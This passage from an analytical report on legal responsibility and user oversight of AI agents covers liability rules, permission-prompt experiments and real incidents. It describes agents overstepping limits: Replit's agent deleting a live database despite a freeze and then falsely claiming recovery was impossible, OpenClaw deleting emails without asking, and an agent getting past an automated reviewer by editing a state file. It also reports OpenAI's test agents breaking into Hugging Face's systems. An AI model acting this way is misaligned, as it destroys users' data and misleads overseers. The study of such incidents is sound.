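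The directive nevertheless does little for the firm with the forged invoice, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally, but not for a purely financial loss. The pensioner might have a claim against her agent's developer if a defect caused the agent to permanently delete her family photographs, but she would have none under this law if it paid her savings to a thief. The directive fits an agent developer's continuing control well, but it does not cover the harm that people are likely to fear most from an agent with access to their bank account.

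### The defence that the AI acted alone

California has chosen a narrower rule. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused a harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously.

The Senate's briefing on the bill cites a similar argument made by Air Canada. In 2022, the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight. Air Canada refused him the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees. The briefing found no case anywhere in which such a defence had succeeded. AB 316 rules out the defence before a better-funded defendant could make a stronger version of it.

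Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about the AI system. The Senate amended it in September 2025. Under the statute, a defendant may still dispute that its AI caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it, and may present evidence of "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". Anthropic could still blame the office manager, and she could still blame the design of the prompt, but neither could blame the agent, which has no money to pay damages.

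Nor does the statute create a new claim. The firm would have to show that Anthropic owed it a duty of care and breached it, and would have to get past any limit on liability in its contract. If it succeeded, the court would reduce the award by the firm's own share of the fault. With a loss L and a share f, the firm would recover

(1 − f) × L

Suppose the forged invoice was for $4,000. If the court put 60 per cent of the fault on the firm because nobody telephoned the electrician, the firm would get back $1,600. The section contains no guidance on how to set that percentage. Because of the word "used", the firm could not use the defence of autonomy either if a third party sued it over something its agent did, even though it had no part in building the agent.

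### What Singapore asks of end users

Singapore has relied on guidance so far. In January 2026 it published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents as advice to organisations that deploy agents. According to a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should at least tell users what actions the agent can take, what data it can access, and what the users themselves are responsible for. Organisations should also consider training employees to oversee agents.

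According to another summary, Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, organisations should also tell people when they are dealing with an agent and provide points where a human can take over. Under the framework, end users should use agents responsibly in return.

This information rule is better for the office manager than the AI Act's because it covers an agent that clears inboxes as well as one that ranks job applicants, and the information goes to the person using the agent. She might still not learn who set each limit, and she would have no remedy under the framework if her employer ignored it.

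On 6 November 2026, Singapore's cyber and digital agencies followed with a joint advisory for private users. The agencies advise people to connect only the apps an agent needs, restrict its access to sensitive accounts, and require permission before it deletes or shares files (Lee, 2026, *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*). *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that users remain responsible for how they use agents and may be liable for what the agents do, depending on the circumstances and the law.

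The advice is sensible as long as the product applies the settings people choose. In Michael and Roesner's tests, Claude did not always do this with email drafts. When a product does not apply a setting, a rule that held the user responsible would penalise someone who had taken the recommended precaution.

Singapore may yet adopt firmer rules. In October, the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). A month later, the minister Jasmin Lau told parliament that the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners to develop safeguards and standards for agents, as AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports.

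### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit is an early test of whether existing law can hold a developer responsible for what its agents do.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) brings claims under two laws, neither of which is specific to AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law bars unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the community. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it had both. It calls the attack "entirely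 foreseeable" and says that OpenAI missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. It also says that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company gave investigators little beyond what was already public. No court has yet tested these allegations.

Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is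 trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every customer who relied on a misleading assurance, the total could be thousands of times larger.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified the organisations affected, and strengthened its safeguards. The claim that every laboratory knew of the problem may not help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because it implies that OpenAI knew too. But it could support an argument that OpenAI took the precautions that were normal in the industry at the time. By early December the case had not gone beyond the complaint and this public response.

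The state's reasoning resembles the economic argument for developer responsibility. According to the complaint, the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That argument is strongest for a bystander such as Hugging Face, which could not have changed how OpenAI ran its tests.

Even if California wins, the court won't have to divide responsibility among the parties in the invoice example, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, no deployer had connected them to its accounts, and no user had approved what they did. The state is also seeking penalties and court orders, not damages for a customer whose agent made a bad payment.

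Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, could help clarify what claims customers can bring, although it concerns ChatGPT's alleged harm to consumers and not an agent's break-in. The suit's ten counts include two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. If the court rules that ChatGPT is a product, customers elsewhere could try the same argument about an agent.

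### One inbox under different laws

The rules give different answers about the forged invoice, as the table shows. None of them excuses the firm from paying the real electrician.

| Rule | Who answers for the stolen payment | What the office manager must be told |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Nobody owes compensation under the Act; an authority could act against a provider or deployer that had breached its duties | Nothing merely because she uses the agent; instructions for high-risk systems go to the firm |
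| Product Liability Directive | Nobody, because the claimant is a firm and the loss is purely financial | No list of limits, though poor instructions can help to show that a product was defective |
| AB 316 | Whoever a court finds at fault under ordinary law, but nobody can blame the agent | Nothing |
| Singapore's framework | Left to other law | The agent's actions, its access to data and her own responsibilities |

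If the agent's mistake that morning is instead to forward the customer's medical letter, responsibility falls on a different party. EU data protection law places it first on the organisation that decided why and how to process the letter, which is normally the firm. Jenkins and colleagues point out that this organisation must also be able to demonstrate that it complied. Anthropic's error rates would not be enough for that, because the firm would need to show why it gave an agent access to a mailbox with medical letters in it.

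Contract law may hold the user responsible for an agent's purchase. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites a model law that UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, offers for national legislatures to adopt. Under it, whoever uses an automated system to make contracts is responsible for them, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in a way its user did not intend. The pensioner would have to pay for the $64 kettle, because the shop had no way to know about her $50 limit. If her agent ordered forty kettles to a one-bedroom flat, she would have a much better argument that the shop should have realised she did not intend the order.

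Under these laws, who is responsible depends heavily on the kind of harm. The developer may be responsible for destroyed photographs, the employer for a leaked letter and the user for an unwanted purchase, even if the same faulty permission setting caused all three. Defenders of legislation have to admit that present laws assign responsibility for some harms but leave others, such as the stolen payment, largely to contracts and litigation.

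### Fixed roles and changing workflows

Critics object that the roles in these laws don't match how agents work. Jenkins and colleagues, who held a workshop with thirty experts in March 2026, found that existing duties are tied to particular roles and sectors that don't fit neatly onto a complete agent workflow. A single task may involve a base model, an orchestration program, plug-ins and sub-agents, each from a different supplier. A firm can be a deployer when it starts the task and something closer to a provider after it connects a new tool.

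*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes a deeper difficulty. The law has traditionally held people responsible for an assistant or a machine according to what they could foresee and the precautions they took, but the user of an agent sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. If the invoice reader and the payment tool were each safe alone, neither supplier may have had reason to foresee a danger in combining them. Suppliers may also keep known weaknesses confidential, so the firm at the end of the chain has to manage risks it hasn't been told about.

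California's and New York's laws on advanced AI avoid some of the classification problem by attaching the heavier duties to large developers instead of to particular uses. *Regulating AI Agents* notes a drawback of this approach, which is that a small company can build or deploy a highly capable agent and escape those duties.

These are good reasons to define the roles differently, but weaker reasons to leave responsibility to contracts, because contracts also depend on roles and let the stronger party define them. Jenkins and colleagues want a way to work out, for each workflow, who controls which decision and when the duty to monitor, intervene or pay compensation passes to someone else. They do not think regulators have to create accountability from scratch. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the organisation that uses the agent as the main responsible party and make its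 suppliers responsible too, according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

In the medical letter example, that proposal would give the customer one organisation to complain to, the firm. If a fault in the agent had sent the letter to the wrong address, the firm could then seek a contribution from Anthropic, but it would need enough money or insurance to pay the customer in the meantime. The Product Liability Directive does something similar for the harms it covers. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them without having to understand the supply chain, and the companies divide it among themselves afterwards.

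### Records that cannot show who was in control

A court can divide a loss fairly only if it can find out what happened. Jenkins and colleagues warn that records cannot support a liability assessment unless they show who controlled each part of the workflow, what evidence that party had, and when it could have intervened. The records of the forged invoice do not meet this standard, because nothing in them connects the message to the payment. The agent's own explanation is not an adequate substitute. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes, a model can produce a plausible account of its reasoning that does not necessarily reflect how it reached the decision.

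An approval in the log can also be misleading. Jenkins and colleagues argue that a person can oversee an agent effectively only if they have the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. The office manager could have clicked "refuse", but if the prompt did not show the account number, she lacked the information she needed. A court would need a copy of the prompt as she saw it to judge her part fairly.

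The AI Act's reporting rules have the same weakness. A provider must report a serious incident if it can establish a causal link to its high-risk system, but with agents, often nobody can establish that link because each company has only some of the evidence. The provider must also investigate, yet *Regulating AI Agents* finds no specific requirement that a system provider report the results.

Legislators can respond by making a company bear the consequences of its own missing evidence. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A developer that expects such a presumption has a reason to keep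 better records. These rules answer much of the objection for the harms the directive covers, but the firm with the stolen payment cannot use them.

Jenkins and colleagues point out that the logs needed for accountability can also become a form of surveillance. A complete log of the agent's morning would contain every message it opened, including the customer's medical letter. The researchers suggest layered records, limits on who can see them, and selective disclosure, so that an investigator receives only the evidence relevant to the question. For the invoice, the investigator would receive the message it came in, the prompt the office manager saw, her answer and the payment that followed, but not the rest of her inbox.

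## Do users understand the controls they are shown?

The office manager can fairly share the blame for the forged invoice only if she understood what she was approving. People who want users to set an agent's limits assume that users can understand the controls and will stop what they don't want, but people who would leave the limits to developers or employers doubt this. Recent experiments mostly support the doubters, though not always for the reasons the doubters give.

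Doubts about whether users understand such controls predate AI agents. Salerno and colleagues summarise studies of Android phones, which found that people paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. Other studies found that people notice a security warning less the more often they see it. But warnings can also become more effective. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), most users ignored early browser warnings about insecure websites, and many more heeded them after researchers simplified the wording, reduced the number of warnings and made the safe choice automatic.

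An agent's permission request is harder to judge than a phone app's. A phone app asks for something fixed, such as access to the camera, while an agent may ask to run a command it has just written. The user has to work out what the command does and whether it fits the task.

### An assistant that exceeds its task

In August 2026 Ting Yan, an independent researcher, published the most direct test so far, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The analysis covers 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day as it sorted an inbox and calendar, got its user to the airport and finished the plans for a trip.

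The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

- phoning the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- reading private messages

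Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, the participant approved or refused every action. In the second, an automated reviewer let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant. In the third, the participant set rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without the participant being asked. All participants saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, including the amount or the recipient.

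Each person faced seven overreach actions, so we can calculate the share blocked under each design from the number of people and the number of overreach actions that ran. For example, the 34 people who were asked to approve each action faced 238 overreach actions in total (34 × 7). Of these, 96 ran, so they blocked the other 142.

| Design | People | Overreach actions | Blocked | Share blocked | Prompts per person |
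|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 238 | 142 | 59.7% | 18.0 |
| Automated review | 44 | 308 | 166 | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 245 | 97 | 39.6% | 10.9 |

These shares match the paper's to within rounding. People with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action, and 14.3 points less than people with the automated reviewer. After Yan adjusts for differences among the actions and for their order, the gaps are 20.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8). Only the gap with per-action approval remains statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

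The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But participants needed time to set them, and the total time saved, about 13 seconds, could easily be due to chance. The saving would grow over weeks of use, because a user sets the rules only once.

### Why people's own rules protected them least

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the other 26, ten allowed a kind of action in advance and sixteen forbade one. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, the "allow" rules let 15 run, the "never" rules blocked 31, and the "ask" rules prompted participants to decide on the remaining 199. They approved 133 of those and refused 66. Participants had therefore approved, at a prompt, 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran, or 90 per cent.

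"Ask" was a reasonable choice for three of the four categories, because each contained both necessary and unwanted actions. Someone who chose "never" for spending, for example, would have missed the ride to the airport. But every action in the private information category was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything necessary, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known in advance which cases would come up.

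It is harder to explain why they then approved so much. They approved 67 per cent of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40 per cent among people who approved every action. If they had approved only 40.3 per cent, the share of overreach that ran would have been

(199 × 0.403 + 15) / 245 ≈ 39%

Their rules would then have blocked about 61 per cent, slightly more than per-action approval did. The weakness was therefore mainly in how people answered the prompts.

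Some of the difference arises because cautious people who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it, which left the more permissive people to answer. But that can't explain the whole gap, because it remains when everyone is counted. The assistant read the private messages of 19 of the 35 people who set their own rules, and of 12 of the 34 who approved each action.

Haste doesn't explain it either, since people with their own rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt and people who approved every action spent about eight. Tiredness doesn't explain it, because the group with the most prompts blocked the most. Yan did not collect participants' reasons. Perhaps someone who has written "ask me first" sees the prompt as proof that the control is working and examines the action less closely.

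In the automated-review group, the reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to every participant, and the participants, who were meant to be a safeguard, let through 46 per cent of them. If the reviewer had refused the ten actions it referred, it would have blocked all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the airport ride. However, the reviewer judged each action only once, before the study, and Yan used the same judgments for every participant, so the finding that it caught all the overreach rests on only seven decisions.

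People who approve a prompt may understand it perfectly well. Nine in ten of those who saw the prompt about phoning the airport approved it, and many may have been glad of the call. The answers participants gave before the simulated day began are better evidence of a problem. In 56 cases, people with their own rules first said that the assistant should never take a particular overreach action, then set an "ask" rule that covered it. When the prompt came, they approved 24 of the 56. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but the "ask" rule did not always prevent actions they had earlier ruled out.

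The experiment was limited in that nobody's money or messages were at risk, the four categories were broad, and the whole session, including the questionnaires, took about eleven minutes on average. The designs also differed in several ways at once, including when people made decisions and how many they made, so the results can't show which difference mattered. Yan recruited extra people for the own-rules group after the random assignment had ended. Among the 94 people from the original assignment, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of them had set their own rules. The study is good evidence that letting users write rules does not protect them by itself, but much weaker evidence against narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular person.

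Participants also rated how much in control they felt and how clearly they understood what each decision allowed. The ratings did not differ reliably between designs. People with the weakest protection felt about as much in control as everyone else, so a vendor can't show that a control works by asking customers whether they understand it.

### What software practitioners can see

Professional users are not much better off. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73 per cent of the 115 software practitioners said they fully understood how their agents behaved, and 24 per cent said they partly did. But 63 per cent sometimes doubted that the agent was doing what it claimed. So at least 41 people, more than a third of the sample, claimed full understanding but still had this doubt.

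The 18 interviewees were more modest, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. They understood what they could observe, such as changed files and finished output, but were less sure how an agent decides what to do, when it will ask permission, and where their data goes. One interviewee could hardly tell what an agent's sub-agents were doing or what instructions they were following. Knowing how machine learning works didn't necessarily help, because the uncertainty was about a particular product.

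Practitioners make up for this by checking afterwards. Seventy-four per cent review the agent's changes by hand, 67 per cent read its reasoning or logs, and 39 per cent use another tool or agent to check the work. Checking afterwards suits programming, where the changes can be listed and usually reversed. The office manager has no such list of what changed in her mailbox, and by the time she reviews a payment, the money has already left the account.

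The practitioners' answers about permission requests show what guides an approval.

| Request or circumstance | Effect on the decision | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only wants to read | More likely to approve | 98% |
| The agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to approve | 82% |
| The access has clear bounds | More likely to approve | 81% |
| The respondent trusts the tool or vendor | More likely to approve | 57% |
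| The agent wants to delete files | Less likely to approve | 69% |
| The request does not fit the task | Less likely to approve | 67% |
| The agent wants sensitive data | Would never approve | 62% |
| The agent wants full administrator rights | Would never approve | 56% |

These are sensible rules of thumb, but they work only if the request shows what the agent will do. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it also changed others. This second agent stayed within its permission but went beyond the task, which is hard to foresee from a prompt that names only a folder.

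People also read less than they think they should. Forty-eight per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 32 per cent said they look at the file named. When asked about attention more generally, 70 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions. So at least 24 of the 107 respondents said they paid close attention but did not say they read requests carefully.

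The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and Salerno and colleagues warn that people usually overrate their understanding. The respondents also built software for a living, so the figures probably overstate how well the general public understands the controls.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when users become less careful as permission requests accumulate. A single programming task, such as restructuring the code that handles logins, can produce dozens of requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34 per cent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike. Deadlines have a similar effect, and another interviewee described approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver.

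Anthropic measured the effect in the trial it used to justify automated review. A research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers a coding assignment without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run whatever the testers answered. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

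Fatigue therefore explains only part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have already had a habit of clicking through prompts, assumed that a test environment was safe, or not understood the command. Whatever the cause, showing them fewer prompts would not have brought their block rate close to the automated reviewer's 89 per cent on the same commands.

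Adding human approval to the reviewer would have made little difference in this trial. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6 per cent), barely more than the reviewer alone. However, the trial favoured the reviewer, because the testers had nothing of their own at stake and the commands were flagrant examples of what Anthropic had designed the reviewer to catch.

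The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is a problem and that automated review is better than constant prompts. But he notes that the automated reviewer missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files before running its tests, and the program that fetches them also steals data. The command looks like ordinary preparation, so a careful person reading the prompt would probably miss the theft too.

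Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most actions are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which is more revealing because a plan describes the work in words before it starts, so they can compare it with what they wanted. But users may also reject a plan simply to give directions, so not every rejection means that they have caught a danger.

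The contrast between plans and commands may help explain why Yan's participants did better than Anthropic's testers. Those of Yan's participants who approved each action read descriptions such as "Read your private messages" and blocked 60 per cent of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 14 per cent of dangerous commands written in code. But Yan's participants had only to supervise and saw just 18 prompts, so the wording can't explain the whole gap.

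*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's reliability, r, as a function of the load ℓ, meaning how much the reviewer is asked to judge. If D of the requests are dangerous, the reviewer can expect to catch

D × r(ℓ)

Adding harmless requests raises ℓ without raising D, so if r falls as the load grows, the reviewer catches fewer dangers. An agent that asks too few questions also misses dangers, so protection rises and then falls as the number of questions grows. The curve in the paper is simulated, and AI-generated personas judged 125 coding actions in place of people. The paper recommends a study to fit r to real reviewers. Anthropic's 17 and 5 per cent are two points on such a curve, for one kind of worker and one kind of command.

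### Asking at the right moment

If people can answer only a limited number of questions well, a designer has to choose when to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) began with a study of eight people who used three real agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, when a small early mistake could have spoiled all the later work. They did not want to check every step either, because then they might as well do the work themselves.

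The participants followed a common routine. They confirmed whether the result looked right, searched back through the steps for the first error, corrected it, and waited for the agent to redo the rest. Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, the first error after a checkpoint falls on step m with probability

p^(m−1) × (1 − p)

The expected time for a stretch of work is the time needed to confirm it plus the expected time to find the first error, if there is one, and redo the steps from there. The method works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the checkpoints with the lowest total expected time. In an eight-step shopping task where the agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.875, it completes the whole task correctly only 34 per cent of the time, so checking before the end is worthwhile.

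Forty-eight people then tried both approaches on simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The chosen checkpoints cut the average task time by 13.54 per cent, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. Almost all the benefit came from catching early errors. Checkpoints saved about 29 per cent of the time when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38 per cent less time, because people had fewer steps to consider.

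The experiment measured time rather than understanding. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had reason to expect errors and look for them. Anthropic's testers had less reason to, because they met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The accuracy figures also describe agents from 2025. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, an agent would complete an eight-step task 92 per cent of the time, and the formula would produce fewer checks. Time is also the wrong measure for the electrician's invoice, because redoing the task would not recover money paid to a thief. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

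Two of their observations bear on legibility. In the preliminary study, the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. One activity list recorded a click on 4 July while the screen showed 9 July, so a user who read only the list would have been sure of the wrong date. In the main study, many participants thought the shopping task was trivial and would need few checks. Agents often failed at it, so these participants were likely to check less than they needed to.

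### Whether an automated reviewer can replace the user

Wang and colleagues argue that no improvement in models will remove the need for people. They examined 59 academic papers, 21 products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Sixteen of the products let users limit which folders or services an agent can reach, fifteen ask for approval while the agent runs, and fourteen let users write policies. They found none that relied on what they call intent anchoring, in which a model automatically checks each action against the user's request.

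They argue mainly that a request leaves things out, as the pensioner's $50 limit did, and that even a better model can't recover what she never said. They add that an attacker who can mislead the agent with hidden text may also be able to mislead the model that guards it. But they find that existing controls either demand too much of users or protect them too little, and describe people as reduced to "OK-button machines".

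The point about missing information is sound, but an approval prompt doesn't necessarily supply that information, because a person who clicks without reading tells the system nothing about what they want. The evidence from products is also less decisive than it looks. Claude Code's auto mode already compared actions with the user's request in April 2026, and Anthropic has since made it the default. Vendors may also favour approval prompts because they are easy to build and leave the decision with the customer. Michael and Roesner found that the main alternative in commercial agents was an AI guardrail that users could not always control.

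Wang and colleagues answer the objection that people can't keep up by citing the history of browser warnings. They propose asking users only about risky actions, letting them narrow permissions as well as widen them, and having the agent raise ambiguities before it starts. The last proposal looks the most promising, because users evidently do engage with plans and only the user knows the answer to a question such as "Is $50 your limit for each purchase or for the day?"

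Ambiguous requests are also where automated reviewers do worst. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the outside experiment in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of overreaching actions. The researchers wrote 128 prompts about running computer systems, in which the goal was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. The agent responded with 253 actions that changed something.

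The reviewer never examined 93 of these actions, or 36.8 per cent, because they were edits to project files, which auto mode lets through. Among the 160 it did examine, it missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones. Together with the overall result of 115 misses among 142 dangerous actions, these figures imply the following breakdown.

| Type of action | Never examined | Examined and allowed | Examined and blocked |
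|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 51 | 64 | 27 |
| Harmless | 42 | 47 | 22 |

The reviewer did worst when the task was to clean up leftover resources. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect but bypassed the reviewer. Overall, auto mode missed 93 per cent of the dangerous actions in these tasks.

Ji and colleagues ran this deliberately hard test before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in the summer, so 81 per cent is not a current error rate for ordinary work. The 93 unexamined actions matter more for legibility, because users who no longer have to answer prompts still need to know what the reviewer covers. Anthropic's documentation explains the exemption for project files, but someone who knows only that "an automated check reviews actions" would probably expect it to cover them all.

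### Testing whether users can predict the agent

To show that a control is legible, a vendor would need evidence that people can correctly predict what the agent may do under it, not just that they clicked a button.

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) gives a reason to test whether users can predict what a control will do. It reconstructs 30 incidents from public complaints about coding agents and examines which boundary each person was relying on when they let the agent proceed. In 17 of them, the control existed and worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One user had put safety rules in a project subfolder, as the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool, so they never took effect when it edited files another way. Yan chose well-documented complaints, so the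 count does not measure how common such cases are.

In a simple prediction test, a researcher could show people the settings exactly as the product displays them, describe specific actions, and ask whether the agent will go ahead, ask or refuse in each case. The office manager might have to say whether her agent can create a mail filter, open an attachment or permanently delete a message. The researcher would then run the agent and compare its behavior with the predictions.

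The score needs some care. Agents carry out most ordinary actions without asking, so a person who always answers "it will go ahead" could score well while understanding nothing. The list should therefore contain similar numbers of actions that the agent carries out, asks about and refuses. The errors also differ in seriousness. Someone who expects the agent to go ahead and gets a question loses a few seconds, while someone who expects a question that never comes may lose a mailbox. A useful measure of this false security is

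F = U / N

where N is the number of actions the agent took without asking, and U is the number of those that the user had expected it to ask about or refuse. A lower F is better.

Wrong predictions can also reveal faults in the product. In three of the 30 incidents, the person understood a firm control correctly and it still failed. For example, a user of Google's Gemini CLI wrote rules against deleting branches of code, and the program listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice. More explanation would not have helped this user, because everything the product displayed supported the prediction. The same applies to the Claude user who chose "Needs approval" for email drafts and got a draft without an approval prompt.

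Prediction alone is not enough, because someone may know that the agent will ask before deleting a file and then approve the deletion without reading the request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests testing attention by planting known errors in an agent's work and checking whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic's trial did something similar with its dangerous command. The paper also proposes comparing an agent's summaries with its raw logs, which would catch cases like the wrong date in July.

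In the studies by Yan and by Salerno and colleagues, people rated their own understanding. Zhou and colleagues measured time, and Anthropic counted refusals. None of them tested whether people could predict what an agent would do under its current settings. A vendor could run such a test before releasing a new prompt or default, and the result would matter if the office manager's case came to court. If most people in her position wrongly expected a changed account number to trigger a new question, "approved by user" would be poor evidence that she had accepted the risk. The firm would find it harder to blame the design if nearly all of them knew that it would not.

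## What incident reports say about who could have prevented the harm

Those experiments put nobody's real data at risk, but in four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, agents in ordinary use put real databases, emails or computing systems at risk. Three of the incidents were described publicly by the people whose data was at stake, and the fourth by the company that ran the agent. In every case more than one party had a chance to prevent the harm, and often the operator of the service that the agent called could have done so most easily.

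### A freeze that existed only in words

Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app on Replit, which writes and hosts software at the user's request. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, published on blogs.ua.es, reports that he used Replit's agent and database. It quotes a Fast Company article based on an interview with Replit's chief executive.

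Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing during a "code and action freeze". The agent still ran commands on the live database and wiped the records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. Leo's Lightbulbs, a newsletter, reports eleven explicit orders to leave the live system alone and about 4,000 fake users that the agent invented afterwards.

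The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, which was false. Replit's quick-start guide describes a rollback that returns the whole project, including the database, to an earlier checkpoint, as The Stack pointed out. Vanlightly, a software blogger, says Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and ran the rollback himself, while Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery. In both accounts the rollback worked, but the agent's false statement made it harder to use.

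The freeze failed because it was only an instruction to the agent, which could still write to the live database. Replit ran both the agent and the database and could have removed that access. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, refunded Lemkin, said the deletion "should never be possible" and promised to separate the agent from live systems. A Replit spokesperson later blamed the model's "hallucinations". A better model might hallucinate less, but Masad's remedy would protect the live database even if the model hallucinated, because the agent would have no access to it.

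### An instruction the agent lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot in which she told the agent that it had continued "until I killed all the processes on the host".

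Yue had taken some care. The same workflow had run well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explains that her real inbox was much larger, so the agent ran out of room for the conversation and lost her instruction when it compressed the text (context compaction). If she is right, the trial could not have revealed the fault, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

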